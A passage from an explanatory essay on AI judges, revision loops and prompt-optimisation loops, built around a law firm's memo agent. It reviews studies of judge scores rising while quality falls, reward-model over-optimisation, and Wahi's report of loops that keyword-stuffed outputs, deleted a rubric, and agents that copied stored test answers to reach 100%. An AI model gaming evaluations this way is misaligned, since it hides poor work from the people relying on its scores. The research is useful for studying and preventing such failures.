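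| The work and the original instructions, in a fresh session | 23.8% | 21.8% |
| The whole history, second review | 21.7% | 22.7% |

A review in a fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the old one, which mostly added false complaints. It was not clearly better than a single self-review. An earlier version of Song's paper reported that it was, but the difference was no longer significant after Song excluded one run whose records could not be verified. A firm that wants a second review is therefore better off running it in a new session, though the review will probably still miss most errors, because every kind of review missed more than 70% of them.

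A new session also can't correct a misunderstanding that the agent and judge share. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Rohan Alexander had seven models write complete data-science projects and mark one another's work. Claude Haiku 4.5 often generated its data and presented them as real, for which the rules required a mark of zero for the whole project. Claude Opus 5.5 gave Haiku's first submissions 2% on average, but Haiku gave them 54% when judging them in a separate context. Haiku's work needed a better model as its judge, and self-preference was probably only part of the problem.

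### Feedback or just more work

An agent in a revision loop gets both advice and more time, and either could improve its work. Alexander separated these effects. In the main experiment, each model wrote a project, received a judge's marks and comments on 26 criteria, and revised the project twice. In one comparison, the models revised twice with the same budget but no feedback. In another, they had the whole budget at once and submitted a single version. The table shows the average final marks given by the six models other than the writer.

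| Writer | Two revisions with feedback | Two revisions without feedback | One long session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94% | 93% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 93% | 92% | 90% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87% | 78% | 85% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 8% | 0% |
| All seven models | 73% | 65% | 63% |

Feedback barely helped the two best writers, which already scored about 90% on their first drafts. It helped GPT-6 Luna by 9 points over revising alone, but one long session helped nearly as much. Haiku gained the most because judges flagged its invented data, which it hadn't identified as a rule violation. Alexander argues that anyone who claims a loop improves a model should compare it with the same model given the same resources but no loop. Anthropic published gains for Outcomes without that comparison.

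The choice of judge also mattered. Haiku's final work averaged 45% with feedback from Opus and 36% with feedback from Haiku. A weak judge helped a strong writer little and may have done harm, since GPT-6 Sol finished at 91% with Haiku's feedback and 95% with Opus's. Each pairing had only three runs, so these differences could be partly due to chance. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave full marks to 51% of the submissions it judged, which left the writer with nothing to fix.

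Models gave all the marks in this experiment, and the writers knew the rubric, so higher marks may reflect better compliance with the rubric more than better analysis. When Alexander planted seven faults, one at a time, in a project that had scored well, only the use of simulated data lowered the marks substantially.

### When scores rise and quality does not

Someone outside the loop has to rate every version to find out whether the loop improves the work or only the score. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reported the first controlled experiment to do this. The experiment used 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. A language model acted as judge, scoring each essay from 1 to 10 and suggesting improvements, and the same model, given a different prompt, acted as writer and revised it. The loop ran for five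 rounds, with GPT-3.5 in both roles in some runs and GPT-4 in both roles in others.

Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds they showed the writer and the judge. Each was shown either one or three, which gave four combinations. With 23 essays in each combination, there were 92 sequences of revisions per model.

Pan and colleagues recruited 23 native English speakers who had humanities degrees or taught humanities to provide the human ratings. Three raters scored each version on the judge's own rubric, which covered grammar and punctuation, depth of ideas, vividness of detail, and style, with an overall score. No rater saw two versions from the same sequence, so none could give credit simply for effort or progress. As a control, the researchers added another judge that used the same model and instructions but was given only one essay and did not influence the revisions.

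With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed and stayed high, while the human scores lagged far behind and fell in the last round. The control judge stayed close to the human raters. GPT-3.5 could therefore score the essays sensibly, and something about taking part in the loop had inflated its scores. Human scores kept rising along with the judge's only for grammar and punctuation. On the other criteria, human scores stopped improving after one revision or declined towards the end.

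The inflation depended on whether the writer and judge had seen the same history. The judge's scores diverged from the human ones when both had seen one earlier round, and diverged further when both had seen three. When one had seen three rounds and the other only one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. A long history can't be the whole cause, because the unequal settings contained more history than the setting with one round each.

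Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads the writer and judge to misread the rubric in the same way, so the writer makes changes that the judge scores too highly. They call this in-context reward hacking because the score stops tracking quality without any change to the model's weights. *MaRGen* (2025), which describes a system of agents that write and review market-research reports, offers a simpler explanation, that the judge may raise its score just because it expects a revision to be better than the previous draft.

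That expectation would explain why the control judge, whose context didn't show that the essay was a revision, was unaffected. It doesn't easily explain why the gap shrank when the judge had seen three rounds and the writer only one, because that judge's context did show that the essay had been revised. But each setting had only 23 essays, so a gap that wasn't statistically significant could still be real.

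The problem was milder with GPT-4. The judge's scores were still too high, but human scores also rose in the later rounds. Both models are now old, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the gap would be today. Its practical lesson, that each version should be scored by a judge that hasn't seen the earlier ones, is still easy to follow. Outcomes does this by starting a fresh judge in every round.

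### Later evidence

The closest later studies mostly lack human ratings of every version. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) had a Qwen model review 984 computational linguistics papers and edit them in response, for ten rounds. In one setting, where the instructions allowed only cosmetic edits, the judge's overall score rose for 36% of the papers and fell for 22%.

That effect looks less substantial when compared with no editing at all. When Hatzel and colleagues had the model score the unedited papers repeatedly, 27% of the scores went up and 28% went down. The edits raised scores for about 9% more of the papers than chance did. Surprisingly, permission to fabricate results didn't raise scores more than cosmetic editing did. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the model rarely used the permission or that the changes made the papers inconsistent. They can't tell whether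 the cosmetic edits fooled the judge or made the papers easier to read.

In *HLER* (2026), a system of agents for economic research, the reviewing agent's average score rose from 4.8 to 5.9 after one revision and to 6.3 in the final drafts. Clarity gained 2.1 points and novelty only 0.3. This fits the essay experiment, in which only grammar kept improving. Revising on a judge's feedback can make the client memo's explanation of clause 14 clearer, but it is less likely to produce a better legal argument.

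*LLM-REVal* (2025) also found that scores rose over several rounds of revising research papers. A manual comparison of 22 pairs of original and revised papers was consistent with the higher scores, but it tested whether the revisions addressed the judge's complaints, which is easier than improving the paper. Most of the human-written papers that still scored low after six rounds were about risks or limitations, even though human reviewers had rated such papers respectably and a leading conference had accepted several. A judge with this bias might keep returning a sound memo because it advises the client against leaving the contract, and the agent could satisfy the judge only by softening the advice.

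### What revision breaks

Agents usually make the changes a reviewer asks for, but they often damage other parts of the work. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. The agents made more than 90% of the requested edits but lost or weakened 16–28% of the content their earlier drafts had covered. Even feedback about formatting, which should have left the content alone, reduced coverage for all five. Citations often became less accurate too. Neither more careful prompts nor a separate agent responsible only for revision solved the problem.

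Suppose the judge asks for a paragraph on the supplier's reading of clause 14. The agent adds it but drops the warning about the deposit while rewriting the page. A judge that checks only whether the agent followed its last feedback would pass the new memo. In Outcomes, the judge rechecks the whole document each time, so it can catch the loss of anything the rubric covers. It would still miss the lost warning if no criterion covered it, so the firm should also compare each version with the one before.

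Some of the damage comes from agents running out of time or tool calls. In Alexander's experiment, 26 of 294 revisions broke a project that had previously run, and in 24 of these the agent had hit one of those limits before it finished. One judge gave a project 99% with a single comment about the discussion section. The agent corrupted two formatting commands in its edit and spent its remaining tool calls trying to repair them, and the mark fell to 89%.

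Feedback can also fail because the judge and the agent miscommunicate. In *MaRGen*, the judge asked for a larger figure, and the agent increased the image's resolution instead. At other times the judge asked for changes to a figure in the wrong section.

### When to stop

Early revisions bring most of the benefit. In Alexander's experiment, the first revision raised the average mark by 13 points and the second by 5. About half of the changes in marks after the second revision were smaller than the differences that appeared when a judge scored the same work twice. *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025) found that quality levelled off after about three rounds while processing time kept growing. Anthropic's default of three rounds is in line with both results, though Rajasekaran's museum shows that creative work sometimes benefits from more.

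Letting the agent decide when to stop revising is risky. In Lee and colleagues' *RefineBench*, models given this choice typically stopped in the third or fourth round, although even the best had met all the criteria on less than a third of the problems.

The firm should keep every version, because the last one may not be the best. Choosing the highest-scoring version is better than taking the last, but the highest of several noisy scores is often partly due to luck. A fresh judge could compare the top two or three versions in both orders, or a partner could choose if the memo is important enough.

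If the memo keeps failing the same criterion, the loop should end before it reaches its limit. Nowicki and Bhat take repeated failure as a sign that the agent can't act on the feedback, so further rounds cost money without bringing the memo closer to passing. The contract may not contain the information the rubric requires, or the judge may be wrong, and in either case someone at the firm needs to read the memo.

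## How grading errors accumulate over repeated rounds

Each extra round gives the agent another chance to write a good memo, but also gives the judge another chance to pass a bad one. This section uses simple probability to compare the two effects, mostly for the law firm's imaginary judge, which passes 90% of good memos and 20% of bad ones. The calculations are illustrations, and real work only partly satisfies their assumptions.

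### Retrying until the judge passes the work

Suppose the agent writes a new memo from scratch whenever the judge rejects one. Assume that 40% of attempts are good and that no attempt or verdict depends on an earlier one. In the first round, as in the earlier example, 36% of tasks end with a good memo and 12% end with a bad one. The other 52% go to a second round, where the same proportions apply. After three rounds, 64% of tasks have ended with a good memo, 21% with a bad one and 14% with no accepted memo.

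Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. If a is the chance that an attempt is good and passes, and s is the chance that it passes at all, then after N rounds

chance of having accepted a good memo = (a / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

The part in square brackets is the chance that a memo has passed, which approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction a/s is the share of passing memos that are good, here 0.36/0.48 = 75%, and it doesn't depend on N. With unlimited rounds, the firm would get a good memo for 75% of tasks and a bad one for the other 25%.

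The outcome is much worse on hard tasks. If only 5% of attempts are good, one round delivers a good memo for 4.5% of tasks and a bad one for 19%. Three rounds raise these figures to 11% and 45%, so four in five accepted memos are bad.

Most firms have a mix of easy and hard tasks, which makes passes in later rounds less trustworthy than those in earlier ones. Suppose attempts succeed 75% of the time on half the tasks and 5% of the time on the other half, so the average is still 40%.

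| Round in which the memo passes | Good memos, share of all tasks | Bad memos, share of all tasks | Share of passes that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0% | 12.0% | 25% |
| 2 | 11.0% | 8.0% | 42% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 60% |

Most easy tasks finish in the first round, so the later rounds consist mostly of hard ones. If a bad memo costs the firm as much as a good one is worth, the firm should stop after two rounds. If a bad memo costs more than three times as much, even the first round does more harm than good, unless someone reads the memos before they go out.

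Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in code. They had models write 200 solutions to each problem in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They accepted the first solution that passed the standard tests, then used a much larger set to check whether it was correct. False passes became more common as the number of attempts grew. When a false pass was assumed to do four times as much harm as a correct solution did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even if computing was free.

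Rejecting good work does less damage than accepting bad work because the agent can try again after a rejection. Suppose the firm switches to a stricter judge that passes only 60% of good memos but just 5% of bad ones. If 40% of attempts are good, then within three rounds the firm gets a good memo in 54% of cases and a bad one in 7%. Within six rounds, those figures rise to 75% and 9%. The stricter judge thus matches in six rounds the share of good memos that the original judge would reach only with unlimited rounds, and it accepts far fewer bad ones.

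A strict judge is a poor choice when the agent gets only one attempt. Iyengar tested a model judge on an agent's fixes for real software problems. With one attempt per problem, filtering through the judge cut the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct fixes and there were no other attempts to use instead. Iyengar's method for choosing the pass mark used no judge for one attempt, a lenient mark for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

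### What feedback and blind spots change

The calculations so far assume that the agent learns nothing from rejection. Suppose instead that the judge's comments raise the success rate by 16 percentage points each round, for example from 40% to 56% and then 72%. The table shows the results after three rounds with the original judge.

| | Good memo accepted | Bad memo accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
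| 40% of attempts good, no feedback | 64% | 21% | 14% |
| 40% good at first, useful feedback | 76% | 18% | 6% |
| The same, but the judge has a blind spot | 74% | 23% | 3% |
| 5% of attempts good, no feedback | 11% | 45% | 45% |
| 5% good at first, useful feedback | 36% | 37% | 27% |

(Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.)

Feedback more than triples the number of good memos on hard tasks, but bad memos still slightly outnumber good ones. Half of the false passes happen in the first round, before the agent has received any comments. The loop ends when a memo passes, so one that passes wrongly is never corrected.

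The judge with a blind spot has the same error rates in the first round but makes a different kind of error. One memo in five misreads the contract in a way the judge never detects, so its feedback never mentions the mistake and the agent never corrects it. The judge passes 90% of memos without a fault it can detect and 6% of those with one. Feedback raises the share of memos without a detectable fault from 50% to 70% and then to 90%.

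Partners who checked only first drafts would measure the same 20% false-pass rate for both judges. However, feedback from the judge with a blind spot also helps memos that misread the contract, because the agent fixes their other problems until they pass. Of the memos this judge accepts in the third round, 21% are bad, compared with 8% for the judge whose errors are random.

Feedback may also teach the agent to satisfy the judge without doing the task better. In Wahi's system for improving prompts, one model drafted changes and another reviewed them. The drafting model could retry up to three times in the same conversation, so it could see the reviewer's earlier objections each time. Wahi warns that such a loop can tailor the drafts to the reviewer instead of the task.

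Having the judge read each memo several times only partly solves the problem. If the judge's errors were independent, taking the majority verdict of three readings would cut its false-pass rate from 20% to 10% and raise its pass rate for good memos from 90% to 97%. But more readings would not help with flaws that the judge misses every time.

Iyengar tested the effect of extra readings with eight model judges. Each reading used one judge chosen at random, and a majority of the readings decided whether to accept the answer. On a set of competition maths problems, going from one reading to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The acceptance rate rose proportionally more for wrong answers, which is exactly when extra readings make the accepted work less reliable in the long run. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each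 accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so voting reinforced those errors.

On difficult science questions, however, nine readings cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. They also raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points when the system had 64 candidate answers to choose from. Neither test involved subjective work, so the firm would have to find out which case its own judge resembles. Checking how often the judge agrees with itself won't be enough to determine this, as *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) also points out.

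### Choosing the best of several candidates

The firm can have the agent write eight memos and keep the one with the highest score, instead of accepting the first that passes. The chosen memo will usually be better than average, but by less than the difference in scores.

Suppose that each score is the memo's true quality plus random noise. Assume that the two are independent, follow normal distributions and have the same standard deviation of one point. The variances add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of 1.41 points. The highest of eight draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the winner's score 1.42 × 1.41 = 2.0 points above average. A formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) then gives its expected true quality, with both values measured from the average:

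true quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise) = 2.0 × 1/2 = 1.0

Half of the apparent gain is luck. A perfect judge would have found a memo 1.4 points better than average. Averaging four readings of each memo comes close to this because it cuts the variance of the noise to a quarter. The winner's score falls to 1.6 points above average, but its true quality rises to 1.3.

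Selection achieves much less when the candidates are similar, as late drafts of the same memo tend to be. If their quality varies only half as much and the judge reads each once, the winner again scores 1.6 points above average but is only 0.3 points better than the average candidate. The firm could not tell from the winning score which of the two situations it was in.

In this model, more candidates never make the expected result worse. With 64 candidates, the winner's score is 3.3 points above average and its quality is 1.7 points above average. But the model assumes that scores are as informative at the top of the scale as in the middle, which isn't always true. Iyengar also tried submitting the answer that a combination of many models scored highest. On the maths problems, this answer was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for a random pick from the answers a judge accepted.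 On the science questions, it was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for accepting answers after one reading by a judge.

### How selection favours bias

Wang and colleagues' formula for a judge's score includes both noise and bias. Taking more readings reduces the noise but not the bias. Choosing the memo with the highest score favours memos that gain most from the bias, so the bias builds up when each round starts from the previous round's winner.

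Suppose the judge rewards a confident tone. Each step towards a more confident tone adds one point to the memo's score but lowers its true quality by 0.2 points, because the agent cuts a qualification the client needed. In every round, the agent writes eight versions of the best memo so far and the judge picks one, with all noise averaged away. The standard deviation across versions is always one step in tone. For quality apart from tone, it is one point in the first round and half as much in each later round, because fewer faults remain to fix.

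| After round | Judge score, points above the start | True quality, points above the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 0.9 |

In the first round, the memos differ enough in quality for the judge's choice to bring a real improvement. By the third, most of the remaining variation is in tone, so the judge mainly chooses the most confident version. If a confident tone did no harm, true quality would level off at about 1.4 points instead of falling.

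Bias inflated the score from the start, but only the third round counts as reward hacking, because true quality still rose in the first two. The firm would see a healthy increase in the score in all three rounds.

### Measurements of over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI were the first to measure this rise and fall carefully. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a large reward model, which rates answers as people would, as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models. They did this either by picking the highest-scoring of n answers or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

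As optimisation continued, true quality rose, peaked and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues fitted one curve for each method:

best of n: true quality = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true quality = d × (α − β × ln d)

The distance d measures how far the answers have moved from the language model's original answers. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 1.1 for 8 candidates and 2.4 for 1,000. The constant α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the benefit erodes.

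The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), halfway to the point where the gain returns to zero. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at about 150 candidates, but 8 candidates already give 80% of the maximum gain. If the firm's judge behaved like this, choosing among a few memos would bring most of the benefit with little risk.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could be optimised against further before quality fell. Using a larger language model to write the answers improved their initial quality but barely changed the amount of optimisation at which quality peaked.

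Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers that differ too much from those the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout its training data, so it gives even higher scores to answers that are far too long. In their analysis, random noise makes the gain smaller than the score suggests but doesn't cause a decline.

The experiment's main weakness is that another model defined true quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model, but it has the same weakness because GPT-4 decided which answers were better.

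Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar curve for a language-model judge with a rubric. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Qwen model's answers to a separate set of questions. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell by about 22 points from its peak.

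If Claude were stricter by a constant amount, that would explain a gap between the two scores, but not why one falls while the other rises. Claude's own errors may have changed as the answers did, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the curves resemble those from the essay experiment with GPT-3.5, where people rated the true quality.

### When a loop with an imperfect judge still improves

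An imperfect judge can still drive steady improvement if its errors are random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed training in which a model writes several answers to each question, a judge passes or fails them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. Their result depends on the gap between the judge's true-pass and false-pass rates, which they call J. For the firm's judge, J is 0.70. If p is the share of bad answers, it changes at the rate

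change in p = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the pass/fail scores. If J is positive, the share of bad answers shrinks towards zero, and the judge's errors only slow this down. If J is zero, nothing improves, and if J is negative, the model gets worse. Rad and colleagues saw the same switch at zero when they added random errors to the scores of a small model learning to write code.

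This is consistent with the retry calculation, where the same judge could never deliver good memos for more than 75% of tasks, because a single verdict decides each task in retrying, while training combines thousands of verdicts. A bad memo that passes by luck has little influence on training when most memos like it fail.

The formula also shows that the agent can improve only if some of its answers are already good. If every answer is bad, p is 1 and the rate of change is zero, because the judge has nothing good to reward. With the firm's judge, progress is about 24 times slower when 5% of answers are good than when half are.

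Training experiments with random grading errors mostly support this theory. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best average score on programming tests was 0.892 when the false-pass and false-fail rates were both 5%, and 0.869 when both were 30%. It fell to 0.781 when both were 50%, which makes J zero. Most of these settings were run only once.

Natural errors can also be harmless on average. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tests that were too lenient but still separated correct code from incorrect code, and found that training did not increase the share of false passes. However, nearly half of the undeserved reward went to code with real bugs, concentrated in a predictable group of tasks.

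A positive J isn't enough if the agent can learn to trigger the judge's errors. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty scoring and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slowed learning, while false passes that the model could trigger at will made progress stall or collapse. In one of the studies, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the model worse than it started, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If half the answers were correct, an 81% accurate judge would have a J of 0.62 and should have helped. The most likely explanation is that its errors weren't random. The firm's judge, at 84%, falls between the two groups.

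J can also shrink as the agent improves, because its mistakes become more convincing. Iyengar found that the standard HumanEval tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by the weak model Vicuna-7B, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, without reference answers, caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Still, Stroebl and colleagues found that accepted programs were more likely to be wrong when they came from weaker models, because those models wrote so many more wrong programs.

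Even a judge that starts out accurate supports only a limited amount of optimisation, which depends on how much evidence about people's preferences went into it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, extended Gao and colleagues' work by varying both quantities. They found that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√ min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the optimisation may use. Once K exceeds about ln M, further optimisation brings no more benefit and risks a decline. Collecting more comparisons raises the limit slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to this expression, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only 40%.

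## Rewriting an agent's prompt and memory on a judge's scores

Revising a client memo doesn't stop the agent from making the same mistake in the next one. To prevent that, the law firm can change the agent's prompt or its memory, where it keeps notes from earlier tasks. Both are text, so a language model can rewrite them without training.

### How a prompt loop works

Suppose the firm collects 60 questions that clients have asked in the past. A prompt loop repeats four steps:

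1. The agent answers all 60 questions with its current prompt, and the judge scores the memos.
2. Another model reads the failed memos with the judge's explanations and diagnoses what went wrong.
3. A model edits the prompt to correct the problem.
4. The agent answers the questions again. The loop keeps the edit if the score holds or rises, and otherwise restores the old prompt.

If the judge passes 42 memos and fails most of the others because the recommendation comes on page two, the edit might add the instruction "State your recommendation in the first sentence". If 49 memos then pass, the instruction stays.

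The fourth step matters because it is hard to predict an edit's effect by reading it. Over about 50 rounds of Wahi's loops, a reviewing model approved six edits that lowered the score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Testing also uses nearly all the tokens, about 45 million in a run with 100 cases, compared with about 15,000 for diagnosing the failures and drafting and reviewing the edit.

A false fail can do more damage here than when the agent is retrying a single memo, where it only leads to another attempt. The diagnosing model treats the false fail as evidence of a fault, and the loop may then add an instruction against something the agent was doing right. A false pass leaves a real fault undiagnosed, because the loop only diagnoses work the judge failed.

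The edits may also overfit the 60 questions. The usual check is to hold out some cases that the improving system never sees, then compare the scores on the two sets. In the 100-case run of contract markup, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases used for editing and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. This is the best evidence in Wahi's report of a real gain, but 10.5 points is only two of the 19 cases, and a model judge scored both sets.

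### OpenAI's recipe for drug-approval documents

Kwatra and colleagues built their recipe around the documents that drug companies submit to regulators. Their example agent summarises sections of a sample application, which is one small part of preparing those documents. The dataset has about 70 sections, and the starting prompt is "You are a summarization assistant. Given a section of text, produce a summary."

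Four checks score each summary from 0 to 1.

| Check | What it rewards | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical names | Repeating the section's chemical names exactly | 0.80 |
| Length | Being close to 100 words (220 words or more scores 0) | 0.85 |
| Similarity | Resembling the text of the section | 0.85 |
| Judge (GPT-4.1) | Preserving the important technical facts | 0.85 |

A summary passes if at least three of the four checks pass or if the average score is at least 0.85. It can therefore pass on the three mechanical checks alone, even if the judge gives it a 0. When a summary fails, a model rewrites the prompt and the agent tries again, up to three attempts per section. For real use, the recipe suggests a target score such as 0.8 and a limit such as ten retries, after which the system alerts an engineer.

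The judge is told to reply with only a number, which gives the model rewriting the prompt little information about what to change. In the sample output, a few remarks accompany the score, but they are as vague as "Key pieces of information are missing." The mechanical checks aren't much more helpful. When a summary is the wrong length, the feedback doesn't give the target length or say whether the summary was too long or too short.

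The published run covers five sections.

| Section | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original prompt: 0.805, fail | Version 1: 0.720, fail | Version 2: 0.762, pass |
| 2 | Version 2: 0.612, fail | Version 3: 0.915, pass | |
| 3 | Version 3: 0.684, fail | Version 4: 0.684, fail | Version 5: 0.920, pass |
| 4 | Version 5: 0.737, pass | | |
| 5 | Version 5: 0.750, pass | | |

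These scores don't establish Kwatra and colleagues' conclusion that the loop worked. The final prompt averaged 0.802 over three sections, while the original scored 0.805 on the only section it was given. The two prompts never ran on the same section, so it's unclear which is better. The loop also allowed the score to fall. On the first section, it replaced a prompt that scored 0.805 with one that scored 0.762, because the lower-scoring summary passed more of the checks.

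The final prompt suggests that the checks rewarded copying. Although the loop was meant to improve summaries, this prompt tells the agent not to paraphrase, omit or even summarise anything, and to produce output "identical in informational content and structure to the input". A word-for-word copy of a long section would score about 1 for chemical names, similarity and the judge, whose rubric doesn't include brevity, and 0 for length. Its average would be 0.750, which is a pass and matches the fifth section's score. Other combinations of scores could give the same average, so this doesn't prove that the agent copied the section. The model rewriting the prompt also had standing instructions to ask for summaries without paraphrasing or omission, so the checks weren't the only cause of the final wording.

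The recipe also includes GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), which searches more widely by keeping a pool of prompts. In each round, GEPA picks a prompt from the pool, runs it on a small batch of cases and has a model revise it based on the results. If the revision scores higher on the same batch, GEPA tests it on a separate validation set and adds it to the pool. It chooses the next prompt to revise from those that do best on at least one validation case. A prompt that does unusually well on memos about leases can therefore stay in use even if its average score is mediocre.

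In a deliberately short run, GEPA raised the average validation score from 0.218 to 0.235. Kwatra and colleagues describe the training and validation cases as separate, but in their code every validation case is also a training case. The new prompt also specifies about 60 words, a length that would score 0.8 and fail the length check. The feedback didn't include the 100-word target, so the model had to set a length without it.

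Kwatra and colleagues present this as a simplified example and recommend that a person approve new prompts in production. A later recipe, OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* (2026), uses comments from both people and a model. It turns them into proposed changes and tests that developers can rerun, and suggests that a developer approve each change at first. By default, the agent and the judge are the same model.

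### A grocery-shopping assistant

GEPA has also improved a commercial system, at least by its judge's scores. In *Build, Judge, Optimize*, Herrera, Sheth and colleagues (2026) describe a grocery assistant they developed at Metis and the delivery company DoorDash. The assistant turns requests such as "my usuals" into a shopping cart. A main agent talks to the customer and delegates tasks, such as searching for products, to other agents.

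The judge gives pass/fail verdicts on criteria such as whether the cart is complete. GEPA first rewrote the judge's prompt so that its verdicts would match human labels more closely. Some of the new rules are general, such as counting an item as in the cart only if the log shows that the agent selected it. Others are very specific, such as requiring pre-inflated balloons to be explicitly described as inflated. The judge's average agreement with people rose from 84.1% to 91.4% across three of the four areas. In the fourth, safety, it was already 100%.

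Herrera and colleagues then used this judge to compare two ways of tuning the assistant. One improved each agent's prompt separately, and the other improved all the prompts together by scoring whole conversations. They tested the results on 238 held-out conversations.

| Area | Judge's agreement with people | Pass rate, prompts tuned separately | Pass rate, prompts tuned together |
|---|---|---|---|
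| Shopping | 95.0% | 79.0% | 85.0% |
| Personalisation | 80.2% | 80.2% | 87.0% |
| Conversation | 99.0% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Safety | 100.0% | 76.0% | 88.0% |
| Weighted average | 93.5% | 77.1% | 84.7% |

Tuning the prompts together worked better than tuning them separately because many faults arose between agents. For example, the main agent became better at passing a customer's preferences on to the agents that needed them. When tuned separately, the agent that searched for preferences didn't improve on the test cases, apparently because its prompt had overfitted.

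The 7.6-point difference is between two tuned systems. Herrera and colleagues report no pass rate for the original prompts, so the total gain is unknown. The judge, rather than people, scored the final conversations, and a model simulated the customer whenever the new assistant's behaviour departed from the original conversation. The improvement in personalisation is the least certain, because even after tuning, about one in five of the judge's verdicts on personalisation differed from people's.

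### How loops reward the wrong change

Wahi's field report, which covers ten sets of test cases in contract review, compliance and code quality, gives the best account of what can go wrong. The judge caused some of the failures, and others came from the labels or the code that processed the scores.

#### Missing scores

One of Wahi's loops tuned the prompt of the judge that rated software from 1 to 5. The model editing the prompt replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. With no criteria to apply, the judge wrote prose without ratings, and the scoring code entered a 3 for each missing one. The original judge was so lenient that a constant 3 came slightly closer to the reference scores. The loop therefore selected the prompt with no rubric, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

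Another edit led an agent to return correct findings as a list instead of in the format the scoring script expected, and the script crashed. A crash like that can give a good edit a score of 0% and cause the loop to discard it.

OpenAI's recipe has a similar weakness. In a second published run, a prompt failed on one section and then passed on the next attempt, just after the scoring had timed out. The code calculates the share of checks passed using only the results that have arrived, so one pass with three results missing counts as 100%.

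#### A wrong label

In the compliance work, software converted reviewers' comments into labels for the test cases. It marked a contract as compliant unless a particular piece of text was present, even if the reviewer had described a violation. One contract that lacked mandatory tax clauses therefore got the wrong label. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and counted this as a false alarm. The loop then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which improved the agent's score.

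The judge had followed its instructions. In a one-off test, the wrong label would have made the agent fail one case, but in the loop it led to the removal of rules that the agent also needed for other contracts. The law firm could cause the same damage by recording one partner's grade incorrectly.

#### Stock phrases

Another judge compared the agent's reasoning with a human reviewer's and gave too much weight to certain keywords, so the loop made the agent begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of those keywords. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent did not get better at finding defects.

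The original 23.1% may have been too low, because Wahi's judges also failed good explanations that lacked a stock phrase. Some of the rise could therefore have come from the judges passing good reasoning they had previously failed. But the preamble would have helped bad reasoning as well, so the new score was no better a guide to quality. The loop found the keywords through repeated editing and scoring, and Wahi points out that nothing in its history had directed it towards them.

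#### Access to the answers

In some early tests, agents could reach stored answers to the test cases and copied them. On a set of 47 contract cases, the same agent scored 100% with this access and 68.1% after Wahi removed it. Across six sets of cases, agents with access always scored 100%, while their true scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%. When every version scores 100%, the loop can't use the scores to select the better prompt.

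#### Prompts that keep growing

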